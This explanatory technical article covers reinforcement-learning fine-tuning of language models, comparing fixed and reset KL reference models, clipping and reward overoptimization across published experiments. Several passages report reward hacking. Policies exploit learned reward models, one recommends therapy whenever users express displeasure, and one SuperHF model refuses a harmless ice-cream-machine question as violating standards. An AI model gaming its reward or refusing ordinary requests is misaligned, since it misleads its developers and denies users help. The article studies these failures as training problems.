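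KLPO uses the sampler as its reference, so it needs no separate reference model, but the sampler changes during training. A developer who wants to keep the policy close to a fixed model has to add a KL penalty to that model, with its own coefficient. Estimating this penalty from old responses again requires correcting for the sampler, so the program then has to track three ratios for each token.

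## What happens when the reference model is replaced during training?

Replacing the reference model with the latest policy is called a reference reset. It turns the anchor penalty into a proximal one. The training target is fixed between resets, but each reset moves it further from the original model. Over a whole run, the penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves but no longer determines where it ends up.

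Resetting the reference model to a copy of the current policy doesn't change the policy. Near the best policy under the KL penalty to the old reference, the gradients of the reward and the penalty cancel. The reset sets the penalty and its gradient to zero but leaves the reward's gradient the same, so the policy starts moving again.

### The effective coefficient

Suppose training solves the anchored problem exactly before each reset. Each period is then a mirror descent step with step size $1/\beta$, so after $T$ periods

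$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the best policy under a single fixed penalty to $\pi_0$ with coefficient $\beta/T$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point. If the coefficient changes between periods, the values of $1/\beta$ add up, so a period at 0.1 followed by one at 0.2 is equivalent to a fixed coefficient of $1/(10+5) \approx 0.067$.

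In the earlier example with three responses and $\beta = 1$, the best response, C, reaches 91% after four periods, compared with 21% under a fixed reference. By then the policy is 2.5 nats from the original model but only 0.07 nats from its current reference, which is the distance usually logged during training.

Real runs seldom reach the exact optimum before the reference is replaced. With the combined update from the earlier analysis, a period of $K$ rounds adds $\frac{1}{\beta}\big(1-(1+\eta\beta)^{-K}\big)$ to $u$, which measures how strongly the reward has reweighted the original model. The table shows the same example after 100 rounds with $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$.

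| Reference reset | $u$ | Equivalent fixed coefficient, $1/u$ | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 21% |
| Every 50 rounds | 1.98 | 0.50 | 51% |
| Every 10 rounds | 6.14 | 0.16 | 98.9% |
| Every round | 9.09 | 0.11 | 99.94% |
| No anchor penalty at all | 10.00 | 0.10 | 99.98% |

With a reset every 50 rounds, each period almost reaches its target, and $\beta/T$ is a good description. With a reset every 10 rounds, each period covers only 61% of the distance to its target. When the reference changes every round, it is the previous policy, so the two penalties merge into one with coefficient $\beta + 1/\eta = 11$. The anchor penalty then only reduces the step size from 1/10 to 1/11.

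*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) uses the previous policy as the reference, so the reference changes every round. In each round, the method samples a group of responses, multiplies each one's probability under the previous policy by the exponential of its standardized score, and trains the policy to match the result. When small transformers had to produce a ten-token sequence exactly, this method failed 7% of the time, while a version that left the previous policy's probabilities out of the target failed more than 99% of the time. A reference that changes every round can therefore be essential to training, even though it doesn't hold the model near its original version.

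### Averaged and mixed references

WARP, a 2024 method, changes the reference gradually by using a moving average of the policy's recent weights. TR-DPO updates the reference during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. TR-DPO either replaces the reference at intervals or blends the policy's weights into it.

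A reference that follows the policy slowly still follows it without limit. Suppose that in each round training solves the anchored problem exactly and the reference then moves a fraction $\mu$ of the way toward the policy, measured in log-probabilities. The reference advances by $\mu/\beta$ per round, so with $\mu = 0.01$ it moves as far in 100 rounds as a full reset would move it in one. (WARP averages weights instead of log-probabilities, so this is only an approximation. It also moves its weights back toward the initial model at intervals, which restores some of the anchor.)

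Giving the original model any constant positive weight in the reference keeps the final value of $u$ finite. Nash-MD, a 2023 method for learning from pairwise preferences, measures each update from a geometric mixture of the current policy and a fixed reference. If the reward is fixed, the penalty has coefficient $c$, and the fixed reference has weight $w$ in the mixture, then $u$ settles at $1/(cw)$. With $c = 1$ and $w = 0.1$, training ends at the same policy as with the fixed reference alone and a $\beta$ of 0.1.

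### Resets in practice

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, also describes an iterative version in which the reference model and the previous policy change at different times. The outer loop copies the current policy into the reference model. Inside it, a middle loop copies the current policy into the previous policy and samples a batch, and an inner loop takes gradient steps on that batch.

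The outer loop also retrains the reward model on the latest policy's responses, with 10% of older data mixed in, because the old reward model may no longer score new kinds of responses accurately. The penalty therefore keeps the policy close to responses that the reward model was recently trained on. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, two passes through the outer loop improved accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, with most of the gain in the first pass. The reward model and the reference changed together, so the test doesn't show how much replacing the reference contributed.

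In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) replaced the reference model every 400 gradient steps while training R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Training took 10,400 steps with a $\beta$ of 0.001. Each batch of 8,192 responses supplied 16 steps, so the reference changed once for every 25 changes of the previous policy. If training had reached the optimum of the penalized objective in each of the 26 periods, the effective coefficient relative to the original reference would have been about 0.00004 by the end. This is a rough guide because GRPO rescales rewards and uses the k3 estimate of the KL. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the paper has no matching run with a fixed reference.

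According to Huang and colleagues, ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, resets the reference because the penalty to a fixed one can come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA report by an overlapping team, describes the same problem. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight stages with a $\beta$ of 0.0001. They reset the reference when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, rather than at fixed intervals. Each reset also cleared the optimizer's running averages.

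Updates should slow as a policy nears the optimum of the anchored objective. If that was the cause, the reset replaced the objective with a less restrictive one rather than repairing a fault in the optimization. The k3 estimate may also have contributed. If the policy samples a token that it has made 10,000 times less likely than the reference did, k3 is almost 10,000 at that token, and the penalty is about 1 even with a $\beta$ of 0.0001. The penalty's share of the reported loss is weaker evidence, because GRPO's reward term averages close to zero even when it has a useful gradient.

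The clearest evidence for resetting the reference model in *Scaling Up RL* comes from its first two training stages. As the first stage continued, scores dropped suddenly on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. After a reset, validation scores kept improving with the same training settings. The reset also cleared the optimizer, which could have caused some of this recovery. Later stages are weaker evidence because they also changed the training data, the reward, or the number of responses per prompt.

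### Is a reset more than a weaker penalty?

If resets only lowered the effective coefficient, a smaller fixed $\beta$ should work just as well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's preferences and trained policies against the second model. They then used the gold model to compare each policy's summaries with reference summaries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won.

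| Policy model | Before RL | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets | DPO | TR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 73.4 |

Resets helped GRPO in three of the four cases and made little difference to DPO. For the smallest Pythia model, no fixed $\beta$ matched the runs with resets. Training with resets and training with a fixed $\beta$ have the same optimum in theory, so the difference must come from how training proceeds.

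The proposed explanation is that each reset starts the next period of training where the reward model is more accurate. Just after a reset, the gradient is large and the reward rises quickly. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and small changes to the weights affect the reward less. The reward model also agrees better with the gold model about the policy's own responses. This explanation implies that resets should be far apart, but its formal argument assumes continuous actions instead of text. Training with resets also takes many more gradient steps, which may account for part of the gain.

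The advantage largely disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where a GPT model judged the responses. Models trained with resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, while those trained with a fixed reference won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%.

Resetting the reference model can also fail to stop overfitting that has already begun. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics until its AIME accuracy peaked, made that checkpoint the reference, and continued training with different KL coefficients $\beta$. Without a penalty, accuracy fell at once, although the training reward kept rising. A $\beta$ of up to 0.1 only delayed the fall, while a $\beta$ of 1 prevented it but stopped further learning. Penalizing divergence from the original base model instead led to rapid deterioration.

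They attribute this to the direction of the KL, since $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ barely penalizes a policy for abandoning solution methods that the reference used. Their own method adds a correct response from the reference model to every group and clips a ratio between mixtures of the policies. With this method, resets every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher accuracy than no resets. This result supports moving the reference, but it isn't specific evidence for moving the reference in a KL penalty.

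### How the best responses can disappear

For Huang and colleagues, the reason for resets is the failure mentioned earlier, in which gradient steps with a fixed reference nearly eliminate the best responses. They measure it with response coverage,

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of highest-reward responses to prompt $x$. This is the average number of responses one must sample to see a best one, so a larger number means worse coverage. If a model gives a best response half the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ is $(2+100)/2 = 51$. The harder prompts account for almost all of it.

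Coverage matters because training can reinforce only what the policy samples. If we sample $N$ responses from the base model and keep the one with the highest reward, the probability of missing a best response is at most $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}/N$. Ideally, reinforcement learning would have a similar guarantee, with the number of samples it needs depending on how often the base model already succeeds. But the policy, unlike the base model, changes during training, and its coverage can get worse.

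REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, takes gradient steps on expected reward. If each response has its own logit $\theta_y$, one step with learning rate $\alpha$ is

$$\theta_y \;\leftarrow\; \theta_y + \alpha\,\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J(\pi)\big)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the average reward. The factor $\pi(y)$ means that common responses move faster than rare ones. The next table compares one such step, with $\alpha = 0.2$, to an exact mirror descent step with $\eta = 1$.

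| Response | Reward | Starting probability | After a gradient step | After a mirror descent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 10% | 9.94% | 12.4% |
| Nearly as good | 0.9 | 70% | 70.9% | 78.5% |
| Poor | 0 | 20% | 19.2% | 9.1% |

The best response has the largest advantage, 0.27 compared with 0.17 for the second. But the second is seven times as likely, so its logit rises more than four times as much. The gradient step raises the average reward from 0.730 to 0.737 but makes the best response less likely. The mirror descent step has no factor of $\pi(y)$, so it makes the best response more likely.

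Huang and colleagues prove that this effect can become extreme. For any shortfall $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt in which the base model gives a best response at least one time in six. REINFORCE raises the expected reward steadily but drives $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ up to $e^{\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$, where $\Theta$ means that the exponent is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so a shortfall four times smaller doubles the exponent. The best response is then so rare that its gradient nearly vanishes, and coming within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward takes at least on the order of $\mathcal{C}_\pi/(\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon})$ steps. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. By comparison, sampling 26 responses from the same base model would produce a best one more than 99% of the time.

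Neither noise nor interference between responses causes the failure, because the gradients are exact and each response has its own parameter. The theorem holds with any KL penalty to the base model, or with none.

### Why a fixed penalty doesn't prevent it

A KL penalty to the base model acts too late to preserve that model's coverage if the policy is to come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward, because the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ must then be at most of order $\varepsilon$. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, the penalty adds a bonus of 0.1 to a response's reward only when the response has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely than under the base model. The gradient then multiplies this bonus by the response's tiny probability.

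A stronger fixed penalty would keep the best responses available but stop the policy far short of the maximum. Resetting the reference model allows a strong penalty in every period because the final policy no longer has to stay near the base model. Huang and colleagues typically use a coefficient that doesn't shrink with $\varepsilon$ and add periods to reduce the shortfall.

### What repeated resets guarantee

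Their general scheme, approximate policy mirror descent, copies the current policy into the reference, trains toward $\pi_t\,e^{\eta r}$ for a while, and repeats. Exact steps would never make the best responses rarer. The new theorem covers inexact steps. If after each of $T$ periods the policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t\,e^{\eta r}/Z_t\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{64\,\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

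then the final shortfall is at most $\log(2\,\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}})/(\eta T)$. With probability at least $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{\log(eT)})$ over prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the base model.

The condition is strict. With $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}} = 6$, $\eta = 1$ and 100 periods, each period must end within about 0.00000005 nats of its target. If every period does, the shortfall is at most 0.025, and the coverage guarantee holds for at least 79% of prompts. This tolerance is sufficient for the proof, but real training may well succeed with much larger errors.

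Huang and colleagues analyse a version of PPO without clipping to show that gradient steps can meet the condition. It samples one batch per period, takes many gradient steps on it with importance weights, and penalizes the KL from the policy at the start of the period. The number of gradient steps is of order $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}B^3/\varepsilon^3$, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the size of the problem's features and rewards. This grows far more slowly than the exponential number that REINFORCE can require.

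The proof relies on a strong penalty, with coefficient $1/\eta = B$. The penalty keeps every response at most $e^8$ (about 3,000) times as likely as at the start of the period, and the period's target gives no response more than $e^4$ (about 55) times its current probability. These limits are loose, but they don't grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Within them, the gradient can be small only when the policy is close to its target, so training can't stall far from it.

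Sampling a fresh batch before every gradient step makes the importance weights unnecessary, but the proof still relies on the penalty. Besides correcting for old data, the reference keeps each period's optimization problem easy to solve. The same framework covers REBEL and the squared-error losses used to train the Kimi models.

The scheme replaces the reference before every new subproblem, so its penalty is a proximal constraint. These results support limiting movement from a recent policy, but they give no reason to keep a model near its original version. The scheme also assumes that training makes substantial progress toward each target. Huang and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of taking one to four gradient steps per batch with either no KL penalty or a fixed reference.

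### What clipping adds

In this theory, the KL penalty defines each period's target and determines how hard that target is to reach. Clipping limits how much one sample with a very large probability ratio can distort the estimate of the objective, so a smaller batch is enough.

If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the ratio of the target to the period's starting policy lies between $e^{-2\eta R}$ and $e^{2\eta R}$, so clipping to this range leaves the target unaffected. With $\eta = 1/R$, the range is 0.14 to 7.4, much wider than PPO's usual 0.8 to 1.2. An upper limit of 1.2 would correspond to a KL coefficient about 11 times the largest reward. A stronger penalty narrows the range, so a developer who strengthens the penalty can also tighten the clipping.

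With these thresholds, the required number of samples depends on the clipping range, not on how large the ratios become during training. The proof assumes that the program can find a near-optimal policy for the clipped objective in each period, but it doesn't show that gradient steps will find one. For the simpler class of policies in the analysis without clipping, the penalty already bounds the ratios, and clipping adds nothing to the guarantee.

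### How far the theory applies

The collapse theorem concerns a constructed worst case. It proves that a good base model and a penalty for moving away from it don't always prevent collapse, but it doesn't estimate how often language models collapse. It also covers only plain gradient ascent, whereas real training uses adaptive optimizers and often normalizes advantages or clips ratios.

The end-to-end guarantees for gradient training assume a softmax linear policy, which scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. They also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. Training such a policy resembles training only the last layer of a network, while RLHF usually changes the internal features too.

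The theory treats a whole response as one action, and a bound of $e^8$ on the whole response is far more restrictive than the same bound on each token. A developer therefore could not copy the penalty strengths and clipping ranges from the proofs into a GRPO run.

### What resets give up

A KL penalty to a fixed reference limits how much the policy can gain from an error in the reward. With resets, the gain compounds, even though the penalty still limits how far the policy moves in each period. Suppose a worthless response has a probability of 0.01% under the original model, but the reward model scores it three points above all the others. With a fixed reference and a $\beta$ of 1, its probability under the best policy is 0.2%. With resets, it reaches 3.9% after the second period, 45% after the third and 94% after the fourth.

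Resets are most dangerous when the reward is a learned approximation of what people want. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models when training R1-Zero because it had found that policies exploit them in large-scale training. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them longer could lead to reward hacking. Resets can still help with a learned reward, as Ackermann and colleagues' results on summaries show. But when they varied the reward model in the AlpacaFarm experiments, resets did best with the most accurate one. With weaker ones, directly penalizing large gradients worked much better than resets or a fixed KL penalty.

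A reliable checker leaves less error for training to amplify, and a fixed reference may then mainly hold back real improvement. But a checker tests only some properties of a response. R1-Zero learned to solve difficult problems while mixing languages and writing reasoning that was hard to read. In the third stage of *Scaling Up RL*, the model began repeating its answers without stopping, and the developers had to add a penalty for responses that didn't end properly. Neither case includes a comparison with a fixed reference, so neither proves that resets were responsible. But both show which qualities are at risk when the reward ignores them and the original model has less influence.

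Developers can recover some of this protection while still resetting the reference. Iterative GRPO retrains the reward model whenever it moves the reference, so the new training data can include errors that the policy has begun to exploit. Developers can also keep a weak penalty to the original model alongside the penalty to the moving reference. In the ideal case, training then ends at the best policy under the weak penalty alone, however often the other reference changes.

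## What happens when one of the two is removed?

When the reward comes from a learned model, removing the anchor penalty lets the policy drift toward responses that the reward model scores wrongly, but keeping the penalty often only delays this. When the reward comes from a reliable checker, developers often drop the penalty and lose little on the tasks they train for, although several studies found losses elsewhere. Removing clipping makes little difference when updates are small and the data are fresh, but reusing a batch several times without any limit on policy updates can ruin training.

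The table shows the four possible cases, each with a typical example.

| | A proximal constraint acts | No proximal constraint acts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor penalty | Both: PPO with the InstructGPT settings | Anchor only: a plain policy gradient with the KL penalty in the reward |
| No anchor penalty | Proximal only: DAPO | Neither: GRPO with a $\beta$ of zero and one update per batch |

A run's settings don't always show which of the two constraints are active. Clipping has no effect with one update per batch, and a "KL penalty" acts as an anchor only if its reference model stays fixed.

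### Both terms: weakening the anchor under a learned reward

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested weaker KL penalties on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers used PPO to train several policies against the same reward model, each with a different $\beta$, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little optimization improved the summaries. As policies moved further from the starting model, one of them to a KL of 250, people liked their summaries less than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores and human preferences became negatively correlated. This shows that moving too far from the starting model is harmful, but stopping training early would also have kept the policy close to it.

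*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a $\beta$ of only 0.001 for models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The KL usually stayed below 100 nats, which kept the penalty below 0.1. On that reward model's scale, a difference of 0.1 means people should prefer the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time. The paper therefore suggests that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

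The policies still exploited the reward model. The researchers trained a second reward model on the other half of the human comparisons, only for evaluation. Its scores agreed with the first model's early in training but were lower later. Some earlier policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers addressed these problems by changing the mix of training prompts and by training new reward models on newly collected comparisons of the latest policies' responses.

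### Does the anchor improve true quality at a given distance?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of distance. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment. It labelled the data for smaller reward models, and PPO trained policies against those. Most runs had no anchor penalty, so they were proximal only. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the gold score in these runs followed

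$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and returns to the starting score at $\log d = a/b$. That is $e$ times the distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

They then added anchor penalties of different strengths, with 1.2 billion parameters in both the policy and the reward model. The gold score still depended only on the distance from the start, and a penalty made the policy settle on the same curve, much as early stopping would. The penalty raised the score from the training reward model at a given KL, as expected, because $\pi^*$ has the highest training reward of any policy at its distance. The gold score did not measurably improve, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores at the same KL.

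Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also note that PPO's limit on each update remained in place and indirectly slowed the policy's drift from its starting point. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty to the reference model did, and they don't know why.

Later work found the same pattern with a language model as the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained five Llama-3.1-8B policies on the scores of a 14-billion-parameter judge, with anchor coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and evaluated them with a stronger model. All five exploited the training judge to a similar degree.

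A fixed reference can also limit real improvement under a learned reward. In summarization experiments, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reference but reduced the KL coefficient to $\beta/i$ in period $i$, which has the same ideal optimum as resetting the reference every period. Reducing the coefficient worked clearly better than keeping $\beta$ constant, but resetting the reference worked better still.

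### Proximal only: no anchor under a learned reward

When Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO without the KL penalty, the model produced gibberish, so clipping alone didn't keep the text readable. *SuperHF* (2023) compared ten KL penalty coefficients in RLHF, with all other settings fixed. The average score at the end of training was −2.86 with no penalty and −2.84 with a coefficient of 0.05. It rose to −1.85 at 0.2 and fell to −2.13 at 0.4.

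*SuperHF* attributes the low scores at small KL penalty coefficients to unstable training. The researchers had chosen the other settings for their best RLHF run, and those settings favour coefficients near the one used in that run. A lower learning rate might have stabilized the run without the KL penalty.

The same paper gives an example of reward hacking from its own method, which replaces reinforcement learning with repeated supervised training. With a coefficient of zero, the model answered a question about how an ice cream machine works by saying that the content violated community standards. It gave nearly the same reply to almost every hostile prompt and to some harmless ones.

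In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) found no harm from removing the KL penalty to the reference model. They trained LLaMA 7B using PPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. These matrices had about 0.2% as many parameters as the original model. The reward model was trained on human preferences. Other language models compared the responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The results are averages over three runs.

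| Anchor | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2 |
| KL, estimated with k1 | 46.7 |
| KL, with negative estimates set to zero | 47.5 |
| KL, estimated with k3 | 49.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of the two policies with their average. The k3 result is weak evidence for anchoring, because k3 in the reward can push a policy away from its reference. Sun and colleagues suspect that LoRA itself acted as a restraint. They lacked the hardware to train all the weights, so they couldn't test this.

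Wang and colleagues' method for uncertain reward models, which has no KL penalty, outperformed both GRPO and PPO. But a related method that guarded against the worst plausible reward reached a peak gold score of only 0.79, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, so accounting for uncertainty doesn't always make up for the lack of a KL penalty.

### Proximal only: no anchor with a checker

DAPO became a common recipe for training reasoning models without an anchor. Unlike GRPO, it drops the KL penalty to the reference. It also widens the upper side of the clipping range so that good tokens can gain more probability in one round, and it samples until each group contains both correct and incorrect answers (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Clipping Bottleneck*). DAPO's developers argued that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, so penalizing that distance is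 unnecessary. Open-Reasoner-Zero, another 2025 recipe, also left out the KL penalty and trained with PPO on rule-based rewards.

In the ideal case, a small KL penalty to the reference model should reduce the final expected reward only slightly. If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and $\beta$ is 0.001, the bound from the earlier analysis limits the final shortfall in expected reward to 0.007. A larger shortfall in practice would have to come from slower or less stable training, or from the way the program estimates the penalty.

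Direct comparisons on mathematics show small differences. *Group Contrastive Policy Optimization* (2025) used a checker to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with and without the KL penalty to a fixed reference model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the penalty.

| Benchmark | Change with the anchor |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | −1.45 |
| AIME 2025 | −1.36 |
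| OlympiadBench | −1.32 |
| MMLU-STEM | +1.50 |

Adding the KL penalty to the reference model lowered the average from 27.16% to 26.50%. The researchers left the penalty out because they thought it restricted learning on hard problems. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a change of 1.45 points amounts to less than half a problem. The penalty improved results on MMLU-STEM, a broader test of science and mathematics.

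Removing the anchor has caused larger losses where the reward covers less of what developers want. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate graphical interfaces with a reward that was only partly verifiable. The training reward rose about equally with and without an anchor, but without one, performance on the evaluation tasks fell and the policy's output became much less varied. A small KL penalty prevented most of this. Offline test scores also predicted online performance less well without an anchor. The correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.76 over all checkpoints together, so developers who use offline scores to choose a checkpoint would be more likely to choose badly.

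In the ARMOR experiments, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped without an anchor, so the same failure can happen in mathematics even when a checker verifies the answers.

### What a model can lose without a strong anchor

Training on one task can damage abilities that its reward doesn't test. *Safety Instincts* (2025) trained models to resist harmful requests by rewarding confidence in their own responses, without a learned reward model or a checker. The anchor coefficient determined how much general ability they kept:

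- With a $\beta$ of 0.0001, the model resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 3.7 on HumanEval, a programming test.
- With 0.005, it resisted 98.3% and had the best general scores.
- With 0.01, it resisted only 93.6%.

A weak anchor made the model safer because the training rewarded safety. This doesn't show whether a model trained on mathematics without an anchor would keep its earlier safety behaviour. That case is closer to the losses on BBH and HumanEval, because the reward would again not measure what the model might lose.

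The same concern arises when developers train a model on several tasks in succession. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an anchor to GRPO that uses only the reference model's correct responses and preserves how the reference divides its probability among them. Without this anchor, Qwen3-1.7B forgot much of its mathematics while learning later tasks. The result supports using an anchor to protect old skills, but the standard KL penalty covers all responses and may not protect those skills as well.

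A model can end up worse than it started even with a KL penalty to the reference model. *Where to Look* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to reach a target viewpoint by exploring a scene. The supervised model succeeded 24.8% of the time. After GRPO, it succeeded 15.0% of the time with a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.05 and 9.4% with 0.01. The stronger penalty reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

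On-policy training also tends to keep a model near its starting point, even without a KL penalty. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), GRPO changed models less than supervised fine-tuning did and caused less forgetting.

### Anchor only: removing clipping

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-7B with PPO on human preferences for helpful and harmless responses. They removed clipping from both the policy and the value function but kept the KL penalty to the reference model in the reward. The reward curves were nearly the same with and without clipping. Across all their models and datasets, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch.

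Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a supervised language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each position, so updates are less likely to be destructively large than in a robot simulation that starts from random weights. They also found that a policy gradient method without clipping had win rates 3.2 to 20.3 points higher than PPO's. That method also estimated advantages differently, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of clipping. They still regard the KL penalty to the reference model as crucial, because text becomes less coherent without it.

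An anchor without clipping can also hold back learning when the model needs new behaviour. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 to add numbers, using a policy gradient method without clipping. The model had already learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, and they now rewarded it for correct eight-digit sums. To succeed, it had to change what it did at a few tokens. With the standard anchor, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often rose and then fell back to its initial level.

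"Ignore the KL Penalty! Boosting Exploration on Critical Tokens to Enhance RL Fine-Tuning" reweights the penalty rather than removing it. It multiplies the penalty at each token by a power of the original model's certainty, which is 1 when the model is sure of the next token and 0 when all tokens are equally likely. With a vocabulary of 16 characters, a model split evenly between two of them would have a certainty of 0.75, and an exponent of 10 would reduce the penalty at that token to 6% of its usual strength. This version learned eight-digit addition much better than the standard penalty did. The penalty can therefore be useful for most of a response but harmful at the few tokens that matter most.

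### Disturbing clipping when there is no anchor

Clipping appears to matter more in the reasoning runs that Yang and colleagues studied. They trained with DAPO, which uses clipping but no KL penalty. In one test, they multiplied each probability ratio by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. Training collapsed when they also used the noisy ratio to choose which tokens to clip. When they used the original ratio for that choice, so that the noise changed only the size of the update, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at about 40%, compared with 37% for ordinary DAPO.

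This doesn't show what would happen without clipping, because the noise let through some tokens that clipping would have stopped but also stopped others that were within the range. The next experiments suggest that ordinary clipping is too strict near the edge of the range. In these experiments, the program multiplies the ratio of each token outside the range by a random number between 0.9 and 1.1, and keeps the token's gradient if the result falls inside. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a ratio of 1.25 has a 30% chance of being kept, and one with a ratio above 1.33 has no chance.

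| Model | Original method | AIME 2024, original | AIME 2024, softened clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | 35.8% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 37.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | GSPO, which clips whole responses | 54.2% | 58.7% |

The gains come from admitting tokens just outside the range while still excluding those far outside it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty in both RLHF and reasoning, but the method still has a proximal constraint.

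### The KL penalty removed in Target Policy Optimization

Kaddour reports one of the largest effects of removing a KL penalty from GRPO. Small transformers, trained from random weights, received a reward only if every token of a sequence was right. The table gives the percentage of sequences with an error, averaged over 20 seeds. GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt and PPO sampled one.

| Sequence length | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO without it | PPO with clipping |
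|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5 | 66.6 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 92.5 | 26.3 |
| 9 | 30.0 | Over 95 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 50.4 | Over 95 | Over 95 |

This experiment compares a stronger proximal constraint with a weaker one. Neither version of GRPO has an anchor, so the result is not evidence that GRPO needs one. The models started from random weights, so there was no useful reference to stay near. Kaddour measured the KL from the policy that had generated the current batch, which made the penalty, with its coefficient of 0.04, a proximal one. Both versions also kept clipping.

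Another experiment in the same paper isolates this penalty further. With 32 responses per prompt, about 90% of groups contained no correct answer at the start of training. All the advantages in such a group are zero, so it contributes only the KL penalty. When Kaddour excluded every group with identical rewards, the final error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. The program made four passes over each batch, and updates from the few groups with differing rewards changed the model's behaviour on the other prompts. The penalty on those prompts pulled the policy back toward the version that generated the data.

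### Neither term

The clearest test of data reuse without restraints also comes from Kaddour's small transformers, using DG, a policy gradient method with neither clipping nor a KL penalty. Final error on a sequence-copying task was 2.0% with one pass over each batch and 48.3% with four. Four passes also gave higher error on seven of eight tasks with more frequent rewards, but the largest increase was only from 0.07% to 4.56%. PPO's robotics results were also worse without a limit on updates.

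GRPO's results were less regular. With one pass over each batch, neither clipping nor the proximal KL penalty could have any effect, and the error was 4.3%. With both active, the error was 37.6% with two passes per batch, 6.3% with four and 1.1% with sixteen. The proximal terms made it possible to reuse each batch many times, but training didn't get steadily harder as reuse increased.

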